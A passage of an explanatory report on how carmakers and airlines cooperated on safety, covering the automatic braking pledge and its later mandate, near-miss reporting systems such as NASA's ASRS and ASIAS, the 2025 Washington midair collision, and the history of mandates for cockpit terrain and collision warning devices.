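| 2010 | At least 75% | | |
| 2011 | At least 95% | | |
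| 2012 | 100% | | Mandate covers all light vehicles |
| 2015 | | 4% | NHTSA announces plans to rate automatic braking from 2018 models |
| 2016 | | | 20 carmakers sign the pledge |
| 2018 | | About 40% | |
| 2019 | | About 50% | |
| 2021 | | | Congress orders a braking standard |
| 2023 | | 94% | Final year of the pledge for lighter vehicles |
| 2024 | | | NHTSA issues the braking standard, to apply from 2029 |

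(The stability control figures from 2009 onwards are the legal minimum for each company, with exceptions for small ones.)

When the companies signed, NHTSA estimated that the pledge would make automatic braking standard three years sooner than regulation could, because it thought 2025 was the earliest realistic date for a mandate. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said in 2023 that cooperation had made the system standard "years before there was a legal mandate". It had, but it is less clear that regulation had to be slower. The stability control mandate took six years from Congress's order to full effect. A braking mandate that moved at the same speed from March 2016 would have taken full effect in 2022, the same year the pledge was due to be met.

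Stability control was probably an easier case, because NHTSA had years of crash data and the rule required nothing new. But the automatic braking pledge may have delayed a mandate by making it seem less urgent. NHTSA promised in 2016 to continue its regulatory work, but did not propose a standard until 2023, after Congress had told it to write one.

Much of the growth in automatic braking might also have happened without the pledge. Toyota had reached 90% four years before the deadline, and IIHS's awards gave companies a commercial reason to offer good systems. The pledge probably mattered most to the companies that were furthest behind. Fiat Chrysler stayed between 10% and 14% for three years while its rivals passed 90%, so competition alone was not moving it quickly. It then rose from 14% to 96% in the last two years before the deadline. GM and Porsche also made large gains near the end.

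Several features of the pledge may explain why these companies kept it. Nearly every competitor had signed, so none faced the cost alone. The annual figures made it public when a company fell behind, and in 2019 Consumer Reports warned that continued delay by GM, Fiat Chrysler and two others would show the need for a mandate. The requirement was also low, which made the promise cheap to keep. Unlike the European agreement on small AdBlue tanks, the pledge set a minimum that any company could exceed. By 2022 most companies' standard systems earned IIHS's top grade, one level above what they had promised.

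### What the pledge left to law

The pledge did not cover pedestrians or high-speed collisions. IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022) reports that research had shown most pedestrian detection systems worked badly in the dark, when fatal pedestrian crashes are most common. IIHS added a night-time test to its award criteria for 2023 and petitioned NHTSA to require night-time detection.

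No one could hold a company to the promise afterwards, either. A company that reached 95% no longer had to file reports. Honda fell from 96% to 93% in 2022 because of supply problems, but recovered the next year.

NHTSA's 2024 standard is far more demanding:

| | 2016 pledge | 2024 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 95% of a company's production | All new cars and light trucks up to 10,000 pounds |
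| Vehicle ahead | Slow by 10 mph in a test at 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both | Avoid contact at up to 62 mph; brake at up to 90 mph |
| Pedestrians | Not covered | Detect them by day and night; brake at up to 45 mph |
| Deadline | September 2022, or 2025 for heavier vehicles | September 2029, or 2030 for small manufacturers |
| If a company fails | Bad publicity | Fines or a court order to stop sales |

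Stopping a car from 62 mph removes almost ten times as much energy as slowing it from 25 to 15 mph. NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

The carmakers' trade body, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked NHTSA to reconsider, calling the no-contact requirement "practically impossible with available technology" and saying that only one vehicle in the agency's tests had met the stopping distances. The group preferred the European standard, which accepts a less severe collision when the car cannot avoid one. NHTSA made small changes in November 2024 but kept the requirement, and the Alliance sued on 17 January 2025. The Alliance's *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation's Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) cited the fulfilled pledge as evidence that the group did not oppose the technology.

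Three days after the suit, the new Trump administration froze pending regulations. The court put the case on hold in February 2025 at the government's request, and *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that it was still on hold in April 2026. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline to September 2031. The public has 60 days to comment, and the 2029 deadline remains the law until the agency adopts a change, although the headline of NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* makes the extension sound final.

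NHTSA says it extended the deadline because 2025 models still have trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Chase (2026), in *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule*, replied that the 2024 rule gave the industry more than five years to comply, almost three of which remain, and that 90% of new cars already had some form of automatic braking. Chase is president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance that includes insurers and consumer groups.

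Her 90% figure does not refute NHTSA's point, because most of those systems were not built to meet the new standard. But the test results are also weak evidence that companies cannot meet it by 2029. Carmakers built the 2025 models four years before the deadline, while their trade body was trying to have the rule repealed, and had little reason to meet it early. One vehicle's success shows that the stopping distances are achievable, but not that every model can achieve them without braking for nonexistent hazards. Braking needlessly at 90 mph could cause a crash, and NHTSA has asked for more data on that risk.

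## Accident investigation and near-miss reporting among rival airlines

Airlines compete on fares, routes and schedules, but they share a good deal of information about what goes wrong on their flights. Some of it comes from public investigations of crashes, and much of the rest comes from reports of near misses, events that could have caused an accident but did not. Airlines and governments built this system over several decades, usually after crashes that earlier information might have prevented.

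### The Comet inquiry

The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, entered service with the British airline BOAC in May 1952. On 10 January 1954 one broke up in the air near the island of Elba, killing 35 people. BOAC stopped flying its Comets while engineers modified them to address every cause they could think of. Flights resumed on 23 March, although nobody yet knew why the plane had broken up. On 8 April another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

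An airliner's cabin holds air at higher pressure than the air outside, so its skin stretches on every flight and relaxes after landing. Metal that can bear a load once may crack after bearing it thousands of times, which engineers call fatigue. Government scientists at Farnborough put a Comet's cabin in a tank and repeatedly pumped water in and out to imitate flights. The cabin split at the corner of a window after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, while the two Comets that crashed had made roughly 1,300 and 900 flights.

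De Havilland had made a mistake that any manufacturer could have made. In its own fatigue test, a section of cabin lasted about 18,000 cycles, but the company had first loaded that section to twice the normal pressure to prove its strength. This stretched the metal at the most heavily stressed points and unintentionally made it more resistant to fatigue than the cabins that carried passengers.

A public inquiry into the Comet crashes under Lord Cohen heard evidence in late 1954 and reported the following February. Boeing and Douglas, then developing the 707 and the DC-8, could use the results of this very expensive investigation for free. Both built cabins that limited how far a crack could spread. American engineers already knew about fatigue and might have done some of this anyway, so nobody can say how many crashes the inquiry prevented.

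De Havilland gained much less. Its redesigned Comet entered service in October 1958, the same month as the 707, which far outsold it. A manufacturer in that position has little commercial reason to explain its mistake to competitors, but the inquiry made the explanation public.

### TWA Flight 514

An inquiry like this begins only after people have died. Before the 1970s, US airlines had no general way to learn from one another's near misses, and a crash on 1 December 1974 exposed this gap.

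TWA Flight 514, a Boeing 727, was heading for Washington National Airport when strong crosswinds stopped landings there, so the captain diverted to Dulles, Washington's other main airport. The fullest account of what followed is the National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB's) *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975). The NTSB investigates accidents but cannot make rules. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes the rules and also runs air traffic control.

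The controller cleared the flight for its approach when it was 44 nautical miles from the airport, without giving it a minimum altitude. The captain took this to mean he could descend immediately to 1,800 feet, the altitude for a much later part of the approach. The side view on his chart, which the crew apparently relied on, showed the 1,800 feet but left out the earlier part of the route. The map view gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for a nearby segment. The captain discussed that figure with his crew but decided it did not apply to them. The aircraft hit a mountain at about 1,670 feet, killing all 92 people on board.

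About half an hour earlier, another airline's pilot had received a similar clearance. He asked the controller for the minimum altitude, accepted radar guidance and landed safely.

United Airlines had learned of the hazard six weeks before the crash. That January it had started a programme that let pilots report safety problems anonymously and without punishment. In October a United crew reported that they had descended to 1,800 feet too early on the same approach and realised it only when they reviewed the chart after landing.

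In response to the report, United contacted the FAA's control tower at Dulles. The airline's representative came away believing that controllers would issue the clearance closer to the airport and monitor flights by radar when they had time. United also showed the chart to several of its pilots, who all read it correctly. It therefore saw no need to recommend any change to the FAA. It sent its own crews a notice warning that "cleared for approach" generally left them responsible for their own altitude.

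The NTSB did not name the airline, but CALLBACK's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996) identifies it as United. United sent its written notice only to its own pilots, but it also warned the tower, which popular accounts often omit. The notice contained nothing a competitor could profit from, so United had no obvious commercial reason to keep the hazard from TWA. It had no routine way to pass the information on.

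Better sharing might not have prevented the crash, because TWA and the US Air Force had already told the FAA that pilots could misunderstand "cleared for the approach", and the FAA had not resolved the confusion. The NTSB listed that failure as a contributing cause. A specific warning about Dulles might still have helped, because the captain had doubts about his altitude and a recent notice could have led him to ask about it.

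### A reporting system run by NASA

Witnesses told the NTSB that pilots and controllers did not report unsafe events because they feared punishment. In May 1975 the FAA invited them to report problems without that risk, but the reports were to go to the FAA itself, which could fine pilots or suspend their licences. In August the FAA agreed that the reports would go instead to NASA, which had expertise in aviation and no power to punish anyone. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976, run by NASA and funded by the FAA.

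A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant sends NASA a description of what happened. Experts read it for urgent hazards and can alert whoever is able to fix the problem. They may call the reporter for details. NASA then date-stamps the part of the form with the reporter's name, returns it to the reporter and keeps no copy. Analysts combine reports of the same event, remove identifying details, and add the result to a database that anyone can search.

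The programme offers limited immunity to people who report. The FAA cannot use a report as evidence against the person who sent it. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it waives the penalty for a pilot who reported within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately, and has had no violation in the previous five years. The returned slip proves that the pilot reported in time. The immunity does not cover accidents or crimes.

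By 1996 the system had handled more than 338,000 reports without revealing a reporter's identity, and had issued more than 2,500 alerts. In March of that year, airline pilots sent 71% of the reports. One alert from the period concerned false terrain warnings near a Californian airport, and another concerned an ambiguous taxiway sign in Louisiana.

Keeping the reporting programme separate from the regulator seems to have been essential. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviewed nine industries and found that few systems try both to learn from incidents and to hold people accountable, because the two aims call for opposite designs. However, voluntary reports cannot measure how common a hazard is. A rise from 50 reports to 100 may mean twice as many incidents, or only that more people have heard of the programme.

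### Pooled flight data

In the late 1990s the FAA began setting up further voluntary programmes inside airlines. In the main one, a committee of airline, union and FAA representatives reviews employees' reports and recommends changes. A 2009 government audit found that the FAA was not getting the programme's full benefit (AIN, *FAA-Industry Safety Program Needs Work, DOT Says*, 2009).

Airlines also began to analyse recordings from ordinary flights. Flight recorders store thousands of measurements, so an airline can see, for example, how often its aircraft approach a particular runway too fast. The recordings capture events that pilots forget, do not notice or choose not to report.

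Around 2008, airlines began pooling both kinds of information in a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, removes the names and combines the data. Each airline can compare itself with the industry average but cannot see a particular rival's results. According to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018), the contributors by then accounted for 99% of US commercial airline operations.

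Pooling helps most with hazards that any one airline rarely meets. Suppose a confusing approach catches one flight in 5,000, and ten airlines each fly it 1,000 times a year. An airline would expect 0.2 incidents a year, and would have only about a 2% chance of seeing two or more, which might be the least it needs to suspect a pattern. Together the airlines would expect two incidents, and the chance of seeing at least two rises to about 59%. (The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the airlines record every incident.)

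In one case, reports showed that the alarm that warns pilots of high ground sometimes sounded when there was no danger, and that pilots were starting to distrust it. Analysts used data pooled across airlines to work out what triggered the false alarms, the industry made two changes, and reports of false alarms fell. Without the pooled data, each airline might have treated its own false alarms as isolated faults.

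### The joint safety team

Between July 1994 and January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, in which 841 people died. A White House commission called for an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years and urged government and industry to work together. The result was the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), founded in 1997. Its members include the FAA, NASA, Boeing, Airbus, airline associations and the pilots' and controllers' unions.

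Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part, described the team's methods in AeroSafety World (2007). The team began with crashes in which pilots had flown into the ground while still in full control of the aircraft, as on Flight 514. One group of experts studied ten detailed accident reports from several countries, listed everything that had gone wrong in each, and proposed 106 remedies. A second group assessed whether each remedy was technically possible, affordable, quick enough, workable in practice and acceptable to the public, and whether it could avoid a long rule-making process. Few met these tests, and after similar work on landing accidents, which produced another 192 ideas, the team was left with 13 projects on the two subjects.

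Each member organisation sent senior people who could commit it to action. Members could speak in confidence, and nobody could pass on another member's data without permission. Taking part was voluntary, but every member was expected to support the projects the team had agreed on. By October 2007 the team had completed 40 of its 65 projects, which ranged from new pilot training to changes in cockpit design.

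### How much of the fall in deaths came from sharing?

The FAA reports that the fatality risk in US commercial aviation fell by 83% from 1998 to 2008. Matthews gives a lower figure of 73% for the team's first ten years. The 73% comes from a model of how many past deaths the team's projects would have prevented, though he presents it as a fall in actual risk.

The team weights each accident by the share of people on board who died, so a crash that kills half of them counts as 0.5. Suppose three past accidents have weights of 1, 1 and 0.5, and experts judge that the projects would have made them 90%, 60% and 40% less likely. The projects would then have removed 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.7 of the total weight of 2.5, or 68% of the risk. The result depends heavily on those judgements, and the people making them belonged to the team whose work they were assessing.

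The 83% figure covers every cause of improvement, though it does not rest on such judgements in the same way. The FAA credits the team "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". Terrain warning systems were probably among the most important of these other causes. AeroSafety World (2009) reported that no aircraft with a working modern system had flown into the ground under its pilots' control. Sharing helped airlines use these systems better, but suppliers invented them and the law required them.

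Chance also affects the figures. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) counts 65 serious accidents on US airlines over those 23 years, equivalent to losing 13.9 full planeloads of people. That averages 0.6 planeloads a year, so one large crash can more than double a year's total. The industry also set its target after an unusually bad run, so some improvement was likely whatever it did.

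Pooled flight data can explain very little of the fall, because ASIAS started near the end of the period. The joint team worked mostly from accident reports in those years, and began moving to near misses only with its later study of runway collisions. Between 1998 and 2008, the companies mainly shared expert analysis and a commitment to act on it. That may well have mattered, since it got airlines, manufacturers and unions to make the same changes at about the same time. But none of these figures separates the effect of this cooperation from the effects of better aircraft and new rules.

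### Why the airlines agreed

Higgins, in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, writes that the joint team decided early that airlines would not compete on safety. The airlines gave up little by agreeing to this, since they hardly advertised safety anyway. They could warn rivals about a confusing chart without losing a selling point, whereas a carmaker that gave away its crash research might lose one.

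The carmakers' 1955 patent agreement removed the reward for inventing pollution controls. Sharing near-miss reports does not have this effect, because near misses are not something airlines invest in producing. Each airline can still train its pilots better than its rivals do.

Fear of losing customers is a weaker explanation than it seems. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) found that a fatal crash reduced the airline's share value by about 1% on average. They found little or no effect on passenger numbers while the government controlled fares and routes, and only weak signs that passengers stayed away after those controls ended. If the airline that crashed loses so little, its competitors have even less to fear.

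A series of crashes may be different, because it can make people doubt flying in general and prompt politicians to intervene. Warren Randolph, a senior NTSB official, recalled in AIN's *NTSB Stresses Importance of Collaboration and Data Use To Boost Safety* (2026) that accidents in the 1990s were almost becoming normal, and that the conclusion was "we have to come together". He added that organisations needed assurance that the FAA would not punish them for what they disclosed. Cooperation therefore depended on government, with a White House commission pressing for it and the FAA giving up some of its power to penalise.

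The joint team also estimated that accidents cost US airlines an average of $90 per flight, or about $1.05 billion a year, and that its plan would cut the average to $32. The plan would cost government and industry $540 million over 13 years. On these figures, the savings would cover that cost within a year of the plan taking full effect, though the team was again assessing its own work.

An airline may not be able to afford to act on the safety knowledge that others share. Following a warning about an approach chart costs almost nothing, but better training and maintenance cost money every year. Rose's 1990 study linked low profits to more accidents among smaller airlines. It compared each year's accidents with the previous year's profits, so it is less likely that the accidents caused the low profits, although poor management could cause both.

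The same concern arose when Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in 1978, which phased out federal control of fares and routes. Critics feared that price competition would make airlines cut spending on safety. But the FAA's safety rules stayed in force, and accident rates kept falling. Rose's 1992 review of the research found no evidence that deregulation had made flying more dangerous. Fatal accidents on US airlines fell from 71 in 1983–2000 to 23 in 2001–2017, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Aircraft and navigation were improving throughout, so safety might have improved faster without deregulation. Still, the record shows that airlines can compete hard on price without a general decline in safety.

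### The 2025 Washington collision

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The jet, which belonged to PSA Airlines and was flying for American Airlines, was landing on runway 33. The helicopter was following a route along the Potomac River that passed beneath the approach. A helicopter flying over the river's east bank at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet would have passed only about 75 feet below a jet on a normal approach. This helicopter was flying higher, and the collision occurred at about 278 feet. The helicopter's crew had said they could see the jet, but they probably had not identified it correctly.

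NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) found signs of the danger in almost every relevant source of data:

| Source | What it held about airliners and helicopters near the airport | Who could see it before the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' reports | 85 close calls, February 2020 to October 2024 | The pilot's airline; ASIAS members in combined form |
| NASA's reporting system | 33 close calls, 1988 to 2024 | Anyone |
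| Airliners' recorders | 78 orders from the collision alarm to climb or descend, 2021 to 2024 | The airline concerned; ASIAS members in combined form |
| Radar data available to ASIAS | 15,214 encounters within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically, October 2021 to December 2024 | The FAA and ASIAS analysts, who did not routinely monitor them |
| Army reports | None | The Army |

The 15,214 encounters became famous after the crash, but most were not near collisions. Pilots near an airport may pass fairly close if they can see each other, and the radar data do not show when they had agreed to do so. But in 85 of the encounters, about two a month, the aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

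Nobody had produced the larger count before the crash, partly because the FAA had no standard definition of "too close". Another common measure, the rate of climb-or-descend alarms in cockpits, missed the encounters closest to the runway because these alarms are disabled below 900 feet during a landing. The airport looked fairly safe by that measure, with alarms on 13.9 of every 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7.

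The organisations that might have acted each had part of the relevant information. PSA belonged to ASIAS and reviewed its pilots' reports, but it had no access to the radar data and did not identify an unusual risk. The Army did not belong to ASIAS and did not collect safety data from its helicopters' flights. Helicopter operators often did not know that they had set off an airliner's alarm, and one changed its procedures after learning this from the investigation.

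The FAA had been told about the danger directly, so the crash was not simply a failure to share information. In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet had a near miss in the same area. Controllers at the airport formed a working group and proposed moving or closing that part of the route. The FAA did neither. The group then asked it to mark the places of greatest risk on pilots' charts, but the FAA refused, saying that "hotspots" were for movements on the ground. The FAA's automated system also flagged 874 encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers mainly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and they classified none of the encounters as a near collision.

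More complete data would have made the controllers' proposals harder to reject. But the controllers knew the airspace better than anyone and had identified the right route. So the NTSB included the FAA's failure to act on recommendations in its statement of probable cause, and listed poor data sharing only as a contributing factor. The FAA had also failed to act on warnings before Flight 514 crashed.

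The FAA also held itself to a lower standard than it set for the airlines. Price (2026) notes in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that the agency required operators to share hazard information with outsiders, but its guidance for its own air traffic service did not require this. Some of the service's staff feared retaliation for raising safety concerns, even though a confidential reporting programme existed.

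Airlines are more willing to contribute data when it is kept confidential, but confidentiality also makes it harder for outsiders to notice inaction. Under a 2012 agreement, even the NTSB needs the ASIAS board's approval to obtain the pooled data, and can request it only in connection with particular airline accidents. An FAA official told The Washington Times (2013) that the secrecy was necessary to get airlines to hand over information. He was probably right about pilots' reports and flight recordings, but the argument is much weaker for radar data, which the government collects itself.

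The NTSB made 50 recommendations, some of them about cockpit warning devices. It asked the FAA to define "close encounter", publish a database of these encounters, and promptly tell operators when their aircraft are involved. The FAA had already removed the dangerous section of the helicopter route in March 2025, after the NTSB issued an urgent recommendation.

Competition between airlines had added to the risk in a way that sharing near-miss reports could not correct. The NTSB found that airlines' scheduling, together with an unsustainable rate of arrivals, regularly overstretched the airport's controllers. Controllers responded in part by sending some flights to runway 33 to make more room between arrivals. An airline that moved its flights to quieter times would risk losing passengers to its rivals, while all of them would benefit from a less busy control tower. The NTSB therefore recommended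 a rule to keep airlines' schedules within the airport's capacity.

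## Cockpit warning systems: built by suppliers, required after crashes

A new cockpit warning device can cost tens of thousands of dollars per aircraft, while telling rivals about a confusing chart costs an airline almost nothing. Passengers also cannot see whether the device is there. Some airlines have bought such devices early, but it has usually taken a law to get them into every cockpit.

### A warning that looks down

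For decades, the leading type of fatal airline accident was a crew unknowingly flying a working aircraft into the ground or sea, as Vincent recalls in *Don Bateman*. Bateman, an engineer at the American equipment supplier Sundstrand, began developing a warning system to prevent these crashes in the late 1960s.

His ground-proximity warning system uses a radio altimeter, which bounces a signal off the ground to measure the aircraft's height above it. An ordinary altimeter uses air pressure to measure height above sea level, so it cannot detect a hill. The system also calculates the closure rate, which is how quickly the aircraft's height above the ground is shrinking, whether because the aircraft is descending or the ground is rising. If the height is shrinking too fast, a light comes on and a recorded voice tells the crew to pull up.

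Suppose an aircraft flies level at 250 feet per second, about 150 knots, over ground that rises one foot for every five feet forward. The gap closes at 50 feet per second, so at 1,000 feet above the slope the crew has 20 seconds left. If the slope is twice as steep, they have 10. The FAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning System* (2000), a later rule, puts the reaction time of crew and aircraft at 12 to 15 seconds. A device that senses only the ground directly below can therefore warn too late in steep country. It also must not sound during normal landings, so it gives less protection once the crew has lowered the wheels and set the flaps for landing.

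Honeywell, which later owned Bateman's business, names Scandinavian Airlines and Pan Am among the first customers (Honeywell, 2014). Sundstrand earned more by selling its device to every airline, so unlike a carmaker with a new safety feature, it had no reason to keep the device exclusive.

### The 1974 mandate

The regulator, the FAA, was the first obstacle to a mandate. In January 1969 the NTSB asked it to have audible altitude warnings developed and installed. The FAA pointed to a device it already required, but this only told pilots when they were approaching an altitude they had selected. In November 1971 the NTSB asked for a true ground-proximity warning, and in a report dated that December it recommended one for every airliner (NTSB 1971). The FAA replied that existing instruments and procedures were "safe and adequate" if crews kept proper discipline. The NTSB answered in April 1972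 that in several crashes something unusual had distracted the crew from watching their altitude, which was when they needed an alarm.

In 1972 the FAA held that existing instruments were enough, but on 12 September 1974 it proposed requiring ground proximity warning systems. TWA Flight 514 crashed eleven weeks later, so the crash cannot have prompted the proposal, though it may have hastened the mandate. The FAA's *Ground Proximity Warning Systems*, issued on 18 December, shortened the time for compliance and gave airlines until 1 December 1975 to equip their large jets and turboprops. Several people who commented on the proposal shared the FAA's earlier view that existing instruments were enough.

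Equipment was arriving late, and the airlines' trade body, the Air Transport Association, expected only 78.5% of its members' aircraft to have the system by the deadline. In October 1975 the FAA allowed extensions to June 1976 for airlines that could show the delay was beyond their control.

The second problem was false alarms. Some systems sounded while aircraft were climbing normally after take-off, cruising at high altitude or approaching a runway over flat ground. The association warned that the industry would have spent millions on "a black box that nobody trusts". The FAA expected hundreds of false or needless warnings a week, and until September 1976 it let airlines take off with the system not working.

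The airlines were right about the alarms, but the alarms did not justify waiting for a better device before installing any. The association itself asked only for time to fix the faults, and said its members would keep installing the equipment. Allowing a few months' relief was a small sacrifice to keep pilots' confidence in the equipment.

Confusing warnings remained a danger. In 1978 a National Airlines Boeing 727 crashed into a bay near Pensacola, Florida, after its pilots took the "pull up" warning to mean only that they were descending too fast. Three passengers drowned. Better warning systems followed, but in 1992 the NTSB found that many airliners still had systems that met only the minimum standard. Airlines that had complied with the mandate had little legal reason to pay for an improvement.

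In 1978 the FAA extended the mandate to smaller jets but left out small turboprops, because it accepted the prevailing industry view that these could pull up quickly enough without a warning system. Accident studies later showed that this view was wrong and that many turboprop crashes had been avoidable. The FAA extended the mandate to small turboprops in 1992, and the manufacturer estimated that their risk of a terrain crash then fell by a factor of 20 to 30.

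### The Cali crash and the terrain map

On 20 December 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 flew into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people. The plane had a working ground-proximity system, but the warning came too late for the crew to climb clear.

Bateman's team had been developing a version that could look ahead, and it reached the market in 1996. It uses GPS to locate the aircraft and compares the flight path with a stored map of terrain and obstacles. The first alert comes about 60 seconds before a possible impact and the next at about 30 seconds, while the older system typically gave 20 seconds' warning or less. A screen also shows the surrounding high ground, so a crew may avoid it before any alarm sounds. The system keeps working when the aircraft is set up to land.

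The NTSB asked the FAA to test this enhanced system and, if it worked, to require it. Government researchers examined 44 crashes from 1985 to 1994 in which business and private aircraft hit terrain. They concluded that the original system could have prevented 33 of them and the enhanced one 42.

This time many airlines adopted the system before the law required it. Lopez reported in the trade publication FlightGlobal that the average price was $92,500 and that equipping about 6,500 US aircraft would cost at least $600 million. American, Alaska, Delta and United had already adopted the system. In late 1997 the Air Transport Association planned a voluntary programme for all its members' aircraft, although Lopez noted that it expected a mandate. These orders were only partly voluntary, like the equipment that carmakers added just before the 1966 safety law.

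By mid-1999, airlines had installed or ordered the system for 3,338 of their 6,907 aircraft. The total hides a large difference:

| Airline aircraft | Fleet | Installed or ordered | Share | Extra crashes the enhanced system would prevent, per million flight hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jets | 5,362 | 3,173 | 59% | 0.038 |
| Turboprops | 1,545 | 165 | 11% | 0.118 |

The last column is the FAA's rough estimate of the improvement over the original system, based on only four jet crashes and two turboprop crashes. Still, operators were least likely to buy the device voluntarily for the aircraft that were most dangerous per hour of flying. Turboprops mostly belonged to regional airlines, and a similarly priced device is a bigger expense for a small, cheap aircraft.

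### The 2000 rule and its cost

The FAA proposed a mandate in August 1998 and adopted it in March 2000. It covered almost all turbine-powered aircraft with six or more passenger seats. New aircraft needed the system from March 2002, and existing aircraft needed it by March 2005, more than nine years after the Cali crash.

Business aviation objected most. A manufacturers' association put the cost of equipping an existing aircraft at $34,600 to $141,163. The NBAA, which represents companies that operate business aircraft, complained that the FAA was ignoring those companies' excellent safety record (NBAA 2000). Others said better pilot training would do more good. The FAA replied that airline pilots had the best training in the world, yet crashes into terrain were still the leading cause of deaths in commercial aviation worldwide.

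The complaint about cost had more merit. The FAA admitted that its first estimates were too low, and it allowed smaller aircraft to carry a simpler system without a screen, which cost about $12,500 installed. For airlines, the FAA estimated benefits of $494 million and costs of $151 million. Those figures excluded all aircraft whose owners had already ordered the system.

After the FAA proposed the rule, several other suppliers developed their own systems, and the original manufacturer cut its prices in response. The mandate guaranteed suppliers a large market, which GM's airbags had lacked in the 1970s.

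One member of the public suggested giving each aircraft a rating that showed whether it had a ground warning system, and letting passengers decide. The FAA thought this was unworkable because an airliner carries so much safety equipment that a boarding passenger could not judge what each piece contributes.

Terrain crashes became far rarer. Aviation Week's *Don Bateman, ‘Father’ Of Terrain Awareness Warning Systems, Dies At 91* puts the rate at 1.5 per million departures when Bateman started work and 0.15 in 2015, when the crashes were mostly in places that did not require a warning system. Honeywell credits the enhanced version with reducing the rate from about one in 3 million flights to less than one in 20 million. An Airbus study cited in NBAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning Systems* found that the rate had fallen 89% since 1999, from 0.18 to 0.02 per million flight hours.

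These figures cover different fleets, and Honeywell was describing its own product. Better navigation and training must also have contributed. The review of 44 crashes is stronger evidence that the devices themselves could prevent most of these accidents.

### Collision avoidance

On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Engineers spent the next three decades trying to build a device that would warn pilots of other aircraft without help from controllers. Prototypes in the early 1970s worked in staged encounters, but they would have given too many needless alarms in busy airspace. They also detected only aircraft with the same equipment, so the first airline to buy one would have gained almost nothing. In this case the technology was immature, and a mandate then would probably have failed.

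In 1978 a light aircraft and an airliner collided over San Diego, killing 144 people. U.S. congressional committees held a joint hearing on preventing such collisions, but no mandate followed. In 1981 the FAA chose a design called the traffic alert and collision avoidance system, or TCAS. It sends a signal to nearby transponders, radio units that many aircraft already carried so that controllers could identify them. TCAS calculates each aircraft's distance from the time the reply takes and reads its altitude from the reply.

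The system then estimates how soon the two aircraft could meet. If they are six nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots, that is 24 seconds. TCAS issues an instruction to climb or descend, and if both aircraft have it, the two units coordinate so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends.

On 31 August 1986 a light aircraft and an Aeroméxico jet collided over Cerritos, California, killing 82 people. The following year Congress required the collision-avoidance system TCAS on airliners with more than 30 seats by the end of 1991, a deadline it later extended to the end of 1993. The law came six years after the FAA chose a workable design, which is a fairer measure of avoidable delay than the 31 years since the Grand Canyon collision.

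Regional airlines flying aircraft with 10 to 30 seats won a shorter postponement, from February to December 1995, for a simpler version of the system. Their trade body blamed development problems and unexpectedly high costs, and Lopez confirms that a supplier had delivered test equipment late. Cargo aircraft remained exempt for longer because the requirement depended on the number of passenger seats, even though a cargo aircraft can collide with a full airliner. The FAA's *Collision Avoidance Systems* (2003) extended the requirement to cargo aircraft weighing more than 33,000 pounds.

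No US passenger airline lost an aircraft in a midair collision between the end of 1993 and the 2025 collision near Washington. The earlier record was much worse. Radar and airspace rules also improved over the same period, so TCAS was not the only reason for the change.

### The dispute over position broadcasts

Since 2020 most aircraft in busy US airspace have had to broadcast their GPS position, using equipment called ADS-B Out. A receiver, ADS-B In, can show pilots the aircraft around them and alert them to a conflict. It can help near the ground, where TCAS does not give orders to climb or descend. The NTSB has recommended ADS-B In since 2008, but the United States still does not require it.

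| Device | Workable design | Legal requirement | Final deadline for airlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-proximity warning | Early 1970s | 1974 | 1976 |
| Enhanced ground warning | 1996 | 2000 | 2005 |
| TCAS, more than 30 seats | 1981 | 1987 | 1993 |
| ADS-B In | By 2008 | Not yet law | 2031, if the bill passes |

Airlines had already tried to delay part of the ADS-B Out mandate. According to AVweb's *Airline Foot Dragging on ADS-B*, they cited shortages and asked for five more years to install position equipment that was accurate enough. Equipment makers denied that there was a shortage and said the airlines were putting off a cost of $100,000 to $150,000 per aircraft. The makers wanted the sales, but they also knew what they could produce, and the airlines had a weaker case for delay than they had in 1975, when the problem was late deliveries.

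A receiver also shows only the aircraft that are broadcasting, so an airline that buys one depends on every other operator to broadcast. That includes the armed forces, which had used an exemption to fly near Washington without broadcasting. After the 2025 collision, the Senate backed the ROTOR Act and the House backed the ALERT Act. In July 2026 the NTSB was still urging the two chambers to agree (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*). By 18 November they had agreed on the ADS-B In requirement but were still negotiating over military aircraft, according to *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026).

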